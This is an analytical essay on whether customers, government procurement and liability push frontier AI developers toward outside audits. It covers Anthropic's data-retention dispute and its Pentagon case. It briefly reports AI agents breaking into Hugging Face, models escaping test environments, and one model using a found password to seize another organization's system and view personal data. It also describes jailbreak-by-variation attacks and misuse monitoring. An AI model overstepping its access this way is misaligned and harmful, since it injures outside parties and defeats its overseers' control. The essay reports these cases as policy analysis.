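Many assurance providers told the DRCF, a forum of British regulators, that customers come to them mainly to protect their reputations, although foreign rules such as the EU's AI Act matter more than they used to. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, spoke to practitioners in 2025 and concluded that customer trust and fear of bad publicity may lead some companies to adopt assurance voluntarily, Computer Weekly reported. But companies that deploy AI mostly worry about reputational damage from their own mistakes. A retailer will pay to keep its chatbot from insulting shoppers, but that doesn't require anyone to inspect how the developer trains its next model.

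### Would clearer responsibility create demand?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed argument that customers could come to want audits of developers. Its several dozen contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which now assess developers, and the lead author's organization, AVERI, promotes such audits. The contributors want auditors to have access to non-public information, and they propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, the second gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's own statements, and the top two are not yet feasible.

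At present, each business customer has to investigate an AI developer for itself, and few have the expertise. A shared audit would spare them much of that effort. A customer that later had to defend its choice of model in court could also show that it had relied on a recognized independent assessment. For these reasons, audited developers would win sales, particularly from governments and regulated industries. Audits would also ease the problem Akerlof described, in which buyers can't judge quality.

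Many customers don't know whether they or their insurers would pay for a loss caused by AI. Brundage and colleagues argue that settling this would create pressure for audits along the whole supply chain. Whoever bore the risk would have a financial reason to prefer an audited model, and developers would seek audits to keep those customers.

Suppose a bank's loan system has a 2% chance each year of causing a $50 million loss, and using a model that had passed an audit would halve that chance. The expected annual loss would fall from $1 million to $500,000. If the bank assumes that its ordinary insurance would cover the loss, it sees little benefit in the audited model. If the insurer excludes losses from AI, the audited model is worth up to $500,000 a year more to the bank. If the policy clearly covers those losses, the saving would go to the insurer, which then has a reason to ask for the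 audit.

The argument works only if the audit reduces losses that the bank would suffer and there is no cheaper way to reduce them. The bank might get the same reduction by having an employee check every rejected application. The bank also has little reason to pay for the whole audit that Brundage and colleagues propose, which would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, information security and social harms such as addiction. Of these, a bank cares mainly about unintended behavior and the safety of its own data. I expect customer-funded audits to concentrate on the parts customers care about unless someone else sets the scope.

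Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that market pressure has limits. They note that some frontier developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, give little priority to business customers or even to releasing products, and that others may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners. They therefore also want governments to make audits a condition of buying AI, and they discuss making audits compulsory for the largest developers.

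The same gap can exist at a company that sells to thousands of businesses. Brundage and colleagues note that developers might keep certain dangerous systems for internal use. Customers have no contract for a model they can't buy, so they have little occasion to ask how the developer tests it, even if the developer's engineers rely on it every day.

### Does safety sell?

Anthropic is the usual example of a company that prospers because it takes safety seriously. It has promoted itself on safety from the start, and it sells unusually well to businesses. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) placed it ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, largely because of its early focus on business customers.

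But a company can focus on business customers without having a reputation for safety, and product quality could explain much of its success. Forrester attributes the spread of Claude Code to its ability to reason through many steps of software development, and reports that some organizations have cut back because of the cost. A customer could adopt the tool because it writes good code and drop it because it is expensive without ever considering safety.

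The third quarter of 2026 offers a rough test, because Anthropic's models lost some of their lead while its reputation for safety presumably changed less. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in three months to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers that weak by the company's earlier standards and says it struggled relative to OpenAI and others. He says this was mainly because users disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

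In the same quarter, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. If customers chose mainly on safety, Anthropic should have benefited. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic reported on July 30 that its own models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. Still, differences in quality fit the quarter's results better than differences in safety do.

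A developer can also lose sales by taking a stand on how its models are used. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models could lead customers to delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

The claim holds up better for safety work that also makes a model more dependable. An agent that stays within its instructions, for example, is less likely to delete a customer's files. The concern about reliability in Futurum's survey suggests that customers pay for this dependability. But they can see much of it during a pilot, so the developer gets paid even without outside confirmation.

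American companies' use of Chinese models fits less well with the idea that buyers reward assurance. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that start-ups and large companies alike were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights, the files needed to run a model on one's own computers. Companies like these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize, according to The Record's account, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs name Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor as examples. They call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

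The report comes from politicians who want to restrict these models, but its account of why companies choose them weakens their case. Brundage and colleagues single out China as producing many frontier systems while lagging on outside assessment. Companies that adopt these models evidently don't require such assessment before buying, at least for some of their work.

Companies that choose a cheaper model can still be careful about risk. A company that runs a model on its own servers keeps its data in-house, which addresses security teams' most pressing concern, and it can test the model as much as it likes. It may also use the cheap model only for minor tasks and a more expensive one for sensitive work. But because customers can switch, there is a limit to the premium any American developer can charge for being well inspected.

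### When customers objected to a safeguard

The clearest case of business customers changing a developer's safety practices began on June 9, 2026. Until then, some companies had used Claude under "zero data retention", so Anthropic did not keep their prompts or the model's answers. With Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, Anthropic began requiring customers to let it keep both for 30 days.

The reason, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping one will work. Software monitored the conversations, and a small group of approved staff could read one only in limited circumstances, such as when the software had flagged it. A tamper-proof log recorded each time they did.

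Customers with strict confidentiality rules objected. Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the policy, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. That report is third-hand, relying on a Reuters story that cited The Verge, and it describes a pause for legal review, not a canceled contract. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* is better evidence because the company had the most reason to play the problem down. It acknowledges that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that required retention. Mowshowitz lists the issue among the causes of the weak third quarter and notes that the prospectus discusses it, though nobody has published an estimate of the lost sales.

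OpenAI saw a commercial opportunity and in August announced a way to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' prompts and answers, as Willing reports. On September 1 Anthropic announced its own alternative, designed with more than 100 customers. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported its public beta on November 24. The records now stay in the customer's own cloud account, under encryption keys the customer can control. Anthropic's software still scans them for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work and stolen passwords, but it sends its warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

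The safeguard stayed in place. According to Anthropic, most of the customers accepted its purpose but wanted control over the data. The new design should work well when a thief uses a company's stolen password, because the company is the victim and will want to act. It looks weaker when the customer's own managers are behind the misuse, because they may be the ones who receive the warning.

From September until the new system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no retention. Anthropic had argued that checking each exchange separately was not enough to catch the most sophisticated misuse, and had thought this risk serious enough to inconvenience its best customers, but it accepted the risk for some weeks.

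Data retention is a developer's own safety measure, so the case is only indirect evidence of how customers would respond to external evaluators. Customers objected because the policy put a burden on them. Admitting METR to Anthropic's offices puts hardly any burden on a bank, so a bank has little reason to oppose it. But outside evaluators will find it harder to study how models behave in real use if the records sit in hundreds of customers' accounts. They might then need permission from each customer as well as from the developer.

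The episode also shows how customers can gain bargaining power as a group. At the third quarter's rate, a customer paying $1 million a year supplies less than 0.002% of Anthropic's revenue, too little to dictate terms. But Anthropic consulted all of the largest American banks and worked with a group that represents their heads of security. Eight of the group's members helped define who would hold the data and the keys, what the software could examine and when a person could look. The requests that Anthropic describes do not include independent testing of the model for severe risks. But customers that got a frontier developer to redesign its monitoring within three months could probably also get it to show them an evaluator's full report, if they made that a condition of buying.

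## Governments as customers

Unlike a bank, a government has to treat the sick and answer to voters if a model helps someone release a pathogen, which gives it a reason to pay for checks on severe risks. Some governments also have their own testing institutes and employ experts on weapons and cyberattacks, so they could ask for the outside evidence that business customers don't request in their questionnaires.

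### How a purchase can require a test

A public buyer can include testing at several points in a purchase. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had gone through most of them before its dispute with the Pentagon.

Governments use eligibility rules to limit which companies may compete for work. A Pentagon agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it the Top Secret facility clearance it needed to support classified projects.

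Accreditation relies on government-recognized assessors. Under FedRAMP, the federal program for cloud security, an accredited private firm usually tests a service against a fixed set of controls, and the supplier pays. Services that pass go on an approved list, so each agency doesn't have to repeat the work. Claude gained approval for the program's highest level in June 2025.

A contract can also require tests after the sale. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new version of Claude before approving it for operations. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and other models. These tests are independent, since Anthropic neither runs nor supervises them, but they mainly serve the buyer's own purposes, as a bank's tests do in a pilot.

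Purchasing differs from regulation because a developer can reject a government buyer's terms, lose that buyer, and still sell to everyone else. Anthropic had no such choice with the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The difference shrinks if a government punishes a company for declining, as Anthropic accused the Pentagon of doing.

### What public buyers ask for now

The White House budget office set the main federal rules for buying AI in April 2025. Agencies must stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, avoid depending on a single supplier and favor American AI. For "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about benefits or medical care, an agency must test the system before using it and monitor it afterward. But the agency can do the testing and monitoring itself, and if the vendor won't give it access to the underlying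 model, it can test the system by sending queries.

A December 2025 memorandum, following President Trump's order against "woke AI", added terms for federal contracts for language models. Vendors must supply documents such as their acceptable use policy and a description of the model, and contracts must require truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A vendor that breaks these terms may have to pay for removing its model. Federal buyers can evidently write demanding contracts on subjects they care about.

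Neither set of rules makes a sale depend on a test by CAISI, and no published federal contract appears to do so. CAISI's agreements with developers are separate from purchasing. Under these rules, a developer could stop cooperating with CAISI and still sell to the Treasury.

Britain also separates testing from buying. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models, while separate guidance covers how departments buy AI. In 2025 the government signed non-binding agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered both public services and work with the institute, but neither agreement made sales conditional on testing.

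European buyers have a more direct tool in the model contract clauses for public purchases of AI, published by a group that the European Commission supports. The version for high-risk systems, updated in March 2025, lets the buyer audit the supplier or send an independent auditor. But buyers don't have to use the clauses, and the supplier may be a software firm that built its product on another company's model, in which case it can't give the auditor access to the developer's records.

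### How much the money matters

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received awards with the same ceiling that summer. The table overstates the agreement's importance because it compares the full $200 million with one year's revenue, while the Pentagon might spend less or spread the money over two years. Anthropic's revenue figures come from Particle News and are recent sales projected over a full year.

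| Developer | Yearly revenue | $200 million as a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $14 billion | 1.4% |
| Anthropic, at its confidential filing to go public | $47 billion | 0.4% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $13 billion | 1.5% |
| Google's parent Alphabet, 2025 | about $400 billion | 0.05% |

No developer would delay a major release for a customer this small. Civilian agencies paid even less at first. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to supply them for $1. The companies presumably hoped for larger sales later. A security clearance may also reassure private customers.

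The Pentagon's influence extends beyond its AI budget because many companies that buy AI also sell to the military. In March 2026, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales*. Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the average yearly ceiling of its Pentagon agreement.

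### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions.

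In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include "any lawful use" language.

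Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's capabilities and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

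At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors, suppliers and partners to end "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, the instruction would have stopped an aircraft maker from using Claude to check its office supply bills. Anthropic responded that no "intimidation or punishment" would change its position.

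The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies moved quickly to stop using Claude. Hegseth made the formal designation on March 3, relying on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. The next day Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two laws. One, known as section 3252, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems when an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that Anthropic did not fit that description. Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude during an operation, but the evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government's lawyers argued instead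 that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a later version.

Lin also found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The restrictions had been in place for two years, but Pentagon officials called them a security risk only after the dispute reached the press. She set aside the designation and ruled against the government-wide ban and the boycott, but the Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor. She reasoned that a government has more latitude as a buyer, but goes beyond that role when it orders private companies to stop dealing with one another.

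The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its use. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Claude's exclusion under this law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic probably meant well but held that its motives didn't matter. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't use an old version forever.

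The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same threat if it refused a demand.

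The disagreement over motive is partly about which acts to explain. A refused contract term can explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own supply chain, but not easily why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from using Claude for unrelated work. I find Lin's account of that second act more convincing.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of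 the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other government business.

### What the dispute cost Anthropic

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to express fears or doubts about working with it. One partner, which had paid Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen.

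Yet Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled between February and its confidential filing. The government's lawyers cited the company's growth as evidence that the designation had done little harm, but Lin gave this argument little weight because she had temporarily blocked the measures on March 26. The growth shows that Anthropic could withstand a month of open hostility and a long legal fight, but nobody knows how it would have fared under a full ban.

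Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, the company also tells investors that its position on AI safety could bring political backlash or disproportionate regulation. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so the lost FDA work is better evidence of actual harm. But the warning about backlash is unusual because Anthropic is describing a reputation for caution as a commercial liability.

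Anthropic's rival xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work, and OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of Trump's order. OpenAI accepted all lawful uses but maintained that its contract and technical safeguards ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. It tightened the wording on surveillance a few days later. Amodei told his staff in a message that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". After the message leaked, he issued a statement through Anthropic apologizing for its tone and offering to keep supplying the military at nominal cost.

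A company that turns down a government's terms can therefore expect a competitor to replace it almost immediately. OpenAI tried to show that it had kept similar limits, which suggests that accepting the terms also hurt its standing, perhaps with its own employees. Some of them joined Google employees in filing a brief supporting Anthropic.

### Welcome tests and unwelcome limits

The Pentagon had serious reasons for its demand. Commanders can't easily plan around software whose supplier might object during an operation. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for any exception to one of the limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he didn't object to that use.

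In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the vendor of an essential AI system keeps control over its lawful uses. There is also a democratic argument that voters can remove the politicians who direct the military but not Amodei.

Anthropic answered that the model can perform badly even when a use is legal. The company had tested Claude and knew more than its customer about how the model fails. It stated its limits openly, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. This seems to me a good defense against the charge of sabotage. It is weaker as an argument that the Pentagon should have signed, since any buyer may reasonably prefer a product with fewer conditions.

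The Pentagon would not accept Anthropic's limits on how it used the company's models, but testing was never in dispute. Anthropic had accepted years of vetting and independent evaluation, and during the lawsuit it briefed officials on Mythos, its new model with strong hacking abilities. Officials wanted early access to Anthropic's models, and by April the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun deploying Mythos.

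The distinction matters for external oversight because cooperation includes acting on what outsiders find. Suppose an evaluator found that a model often mistook civilians for soldiers, and the developer then banned its use in weapons. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the developer would have to lift the ban or lose the contract. It could still warn the Pentagon or try to fix the model, but it could not use the simplest and fastest remedy. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for many agencies, proposed a similar clause for civilian contracts.

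### Audits as a condition of sale

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments require independent audits of the AI developers they buy from. The Pentagon already does something similar for cybersecurity. In November 2025 it began phasing in a rule that will require many contractors handling sensitive information to get a certificate from an accredited private assessor. It had announced the program in 2019, when the underlying security standards already existed. Audits of severe AI risks would need new standards as well as new auditors, so they could take longer to introduce.

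The other difficulty is that government contracts may be worth less to a developer than an audit would cost. The hypothetical developer described earlier, with $50 billion in revenue, would lose $1 billion a year to delay and $750 million to disclosure. If federal agencies supplied 1% of its revenue, it could lose at most $500 million in sales by refusing the audit, so it would refuse unless other customers also valued the audit. Developers would more readily accept an audit that ran alongside normal development and delayed nothing, but it would probably have less power to hold up a dangerous release.

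The government could increase the pressure by extending the condition to the AI that contractors use. Rao's estimate suggests how much more money that would involve. This approach has legal limits, because Lin found that Hegseth had no authority to control contractors' unrelated business. A rule covering only AI used in government work would be easier to defend in court, and companies might still find it simpler to buy one audited model for everything.

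The scope of the audit would matter as much as the requirement. Anthropic sells the government a special version of Claude with fewer safeguards than the commercial one. The public would therefore learn little about the commercial version from a test of the government version, and even less about models the company keeps for itself. To reduce severe risks, an agency would have to require an audit of the whole developer, including its training and internal use of AI.

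I think the proposal is worth adopting even though federal sales are small. A public requirement would push auditors and developers to agree on standards, which banks and insurers could then use. But the requirement would be fragile, because the officials who write an audit clause can also drop it or add a clause that forbids limits on use, and a new administration may have different ideas about what makes an AI system trustworthy.

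### Barring Chinese models

In a November report on American companies' use of Chinese models, House chairs recommended barring those models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Their security concerns are reasonable, and a bar would move some business to American developers, but it would not require anything of those developers in return. An American company that refused every outside test would still qualify, and with fewer cheap competitors it would have less reason to distinguish itself by undergoing thorough inspection.

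A ban on Chinese models would also be hard to enforce. Anyone can download one, modify it and sell it under another name, and a contractor whose programmers use an American coding tool may not know which model the tool uses. To comply, contractors would need suppliers to disclose the origin of their models. That disclosure would also help auditors, who need to know which model a product uses.

Agencies could instead set the same safety and security tests for every model. CAISI has shown that a government can run such tests without the developer's help when a model's weights are public. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions. A purchasing rule based on such results could exclude that model under a standard that also applied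 to American companies. Tests of behavior might miss a well-hidden backdoor, so some restrictions based on origin may still make sense for military systems.

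## Lawsuits and legal liability

Banks and government agencies can put pressure on a developer by refusing to buy its model. People who aren't customers lack that leverage, but they can sue if the model injures them. Of all the commercial pressures on developers, liability comes closest to meeting the externality objection, because it can make a developer pay for harm to strangers. Weil and Arnold (2025) compare liability to a carbon price in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on the group's findings. Nobody can measure AI risk well enough to tax it in advance, but after an accident the victims will usually be able to trace the harm to a particular system and the company behind it.

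### How care protects a developer in court

Most American claims over accidental injury are negligence claims. The injured person must show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused the harm.

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was away. He reasoned that an owner who skips a precaution is negligent if

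B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose an AI agent has a 1% chance of wiping customers' records and causing $500 million in losses. Testing and repairs costing $2 million would cut that chance to 0.2%. They would save $4 million in expected losses, so a developer that skipped them would be negligent under Hand's formula. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but lawyers on both sides argue about the same three quantities.

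A developer that is sued can tell the jury about tests it paid for. Weil and Arnold note that companies can already offer their use of best practices as evidence of reasonable care. An outsider's report should carry more weight than the company's own records, especially if the outsider was free to publish criticism. But tests by a good internal team may be enough to persuade the jury that the company was careful. Liability therefore gives developers a stronger reason to test than to let outsiders do the testing.

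Rivals' practices can also affect a developer's liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not yet supply radios, but Hand wrote that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. Anthropic has given evaluators desks in its offices, and OpenAI has begun a pilot. A lawyer suing one of their competitors could ask why that company had done neither.

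### Whether a model is a product

Someone injured by a defective product can often win a lawsuit without proving that the maker was careless. American courts recognize defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. In design cases, courts in many states ask whether the maker could have used a safer design at reasonable cost. In warning cases, they ask whether the maker told users about dangers it knew of or should have known of. Test results may show that a safer version of an AI model was available, and a developer that has them can't claim ignorance of the dangers they reveal. Publishing an evaluator's report may also count as part of the warning.

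These rules generally don't apply to services, and it is unsettled whether AI is a product or a service. Anthropic warned investors that it could face claims for negligence, defective products, failure to warn and breaches of consumer law, according to Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*. The company also said this unsettled question could affect how much it ultimately owes. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims go ahead against Character.AI, a smaller chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. Other judges need not follow this early ruling by one trial court.

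A 2024 EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and it is due to cover products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. If a developer refuses a court order to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results, the court can presume that the product was defective.

AI agents add to the uncertainty about liability. They may have deep access to a customer's systems for days, and they can delete data or move money before anyone notices. Anthropic told investors that it is unclear whether the law will treat AI systems like online platforms, which American law protects from most claims over what their users post. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that it is also unclear when an agent's action binds the person who deployed it. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which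 enforces consumer protection law, has rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own. He suggested that responsibility would fall on developers or on the users who instruct the agents, but also asked whether an innocent user should be held responsible for a result that no one foresaw.

### When a test becomes evidence for the other side

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents through a process called discovery. If an AI developer ignored an evaluator's warning, that warning would be among the most damaging documents a plaintiff could find, because it would show that the developer knew of the danger. It may also lead a jury to award punitive damages on top of compensation.

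Lawyers can sometimes keep a report confidential by commissioning it for a lawsuit, but this is unreliable. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach. The bank's lawyers had arranged the work, but the court found that the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. That reasoning applies even more strongly to routine evaluations of AI models. A company that still hoped for secrecy would have to stop the evaluator from publishing, which would defeat much of the purpose of an external evaluation.

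A hypothetical example shows when the fear of legal discovery outweighs the protection that testing gives. A developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a serious flaw. If unfixed, the flaw has a 20% chance of causing an accident that does $500 million in damage. If the developer never tested the model, plaintiffs have no test records and win only half the time. If it tested the model and ignored the result, they always win, and the jury triples the award to $1.5 billion. The test costs $2 million. The table shows the developer's total expected cost.

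| $ million | Repair costs $20 million | Repair costs $60 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Don't test | 5 | 5 |
| Test, and repair any flaw | 4 | 8 |
| Test, and ignore the result | 32 | 32 |

Ignoring a bad result is always the developer's worst choice, so legal discovery gives a developer that has tested its model a reason to act on the results. But when repairs are expensive, the developer does best by not testing. This is bad for everyone else, because the untested model causes $10 million of expected damage, which the developer could prevent for $8 million.

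The answer changes if courts treat the failure to test as negligence. Plaintiffs would then win every case against an untested model, the first row would rise to 10, and testing would be the cheapest choice in both columns. This is why the tugboat case matters. A developer can plead ignorance fairly safely while outside testing is rare, but a jury is less likely to accept that excuse once most of the developer's rivals use outside testing.

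Testing can also cause harm that leads to a legal claim. Almazora reports that four of Anthropic's models broke out of their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. During cybersecurity tests with an outside partner, someone had mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet. One early model found a stored password, used it to take control of another organization's system and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic notified everyone affected and has suspended some of its cybersecurity evaluations before release. Better isolation would address the problem directly, but a cautious lawyer could wrongly advise against such tests altogether.

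### Harms too large to pay for

The judgment-proof problem weakens liability most for the largest harms. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, according to Mowshowitz. A hypothetical developer with that much money and no other assets would pay for any harm it caused, but only up to $131 billion. It could spend $600 million on a precaution, such as much stronger security and a long outside evaluation. The table compares two dangers that the precaution might reduce.

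| | $2 trillion harm | $20 billion harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance without the precaution | 0.1% | 10% |
| Chance with the precaution | 0.05% | 5% |
| Expected saving to society | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Most the company could pay | $131 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected saving to the company | $66 million | $1 billion |
| Does it spend $600 million? | No | Yes |

The developer buys the precaution only against the smaller harm, which it could pay for in full. A negligence rule would slightly increase its incentive to guard against the larger harm, because taking the precaution might free it from liability altogether, but that would save it only $131 million.

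The developer's cash understates what its owners could lose. If investors valued the developer at $2 trillion, and the catastrophe made its shares worthless, the precaution would save the owners the full $1 billion. So liability should deter a developer more as it becomes more valuable, at least until the possible harm again exceeds the company's value. Victims might still collect very little. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, and after a disaster those suppliers would compete with the victims for whatever money was left. Anthropic told investors that a severe incident could create losses beyond the capacity of the whole insurance industry, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

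One remedy is to charge companies for near misses. Weil and Arnold cite a framework of Weil's in which courts would add punitive damages after a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. Suppose 100 accidents costing $50 million each happen for every one that costs $2 trillion. Adding $20 billion to each smaller award would make developers pay for the catastrophe in advance, in amounts they could afford. The constitutional obstacle is that the Supreme Court has indicated punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and these would be 400 times as large. A legislature could impose similar charges as fines, but it would have to agree on how close each accident came to disaster.

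### The lawsuits so far

The lawsuits over harm to users concern much smaller, more familiar dangers. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Dozens of private suits against the company followed, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and British Columbia sued in September.

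On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages users to hurt themselves or others. The states are suing under consumer protection laws, and accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and failing to disclose known risks.

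The outcome of a consumer protection suit depends largely on whether the company's public statements were true, so a developer has some reason to have outsiders check its safety claims before it makes them. It could also make fewer or weaker claims, which costs nothing.

OpenAI could have to pay a large sum. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the states sued soon after Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety. That settlement is larger than OpenAI's 2025 revenue. But the coalition against OpenAI is much smaller than the group of 42 attorneys general who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, and no court has yet ruled on the new claims.

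Beyond their demands about teenagers and chatbots, some of the states want the courts to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless the company can demonstrate that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A judge who agreed would need someone to assess that demonstration, and an outside evaluator would be the obvious choice. But an order about training would go far beyond a remedy for misleading advertising, so the states are more likely to win penalties and product changes.

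Anthropic's largest legal settlement was with authors who sued it for downloading pirated copies of books. In June 2025 a judge ruled that training on books was lawful but building a library from pirated files was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion and agreed to destroy the files. It paid a $450 million installment on August 19, 2026, and owes another by September 25, 2027, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Its insurance did not cover the whole settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The settlement equals about eight days of Anthropic's revenue at the third quarter's rate.

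### What the companies changed

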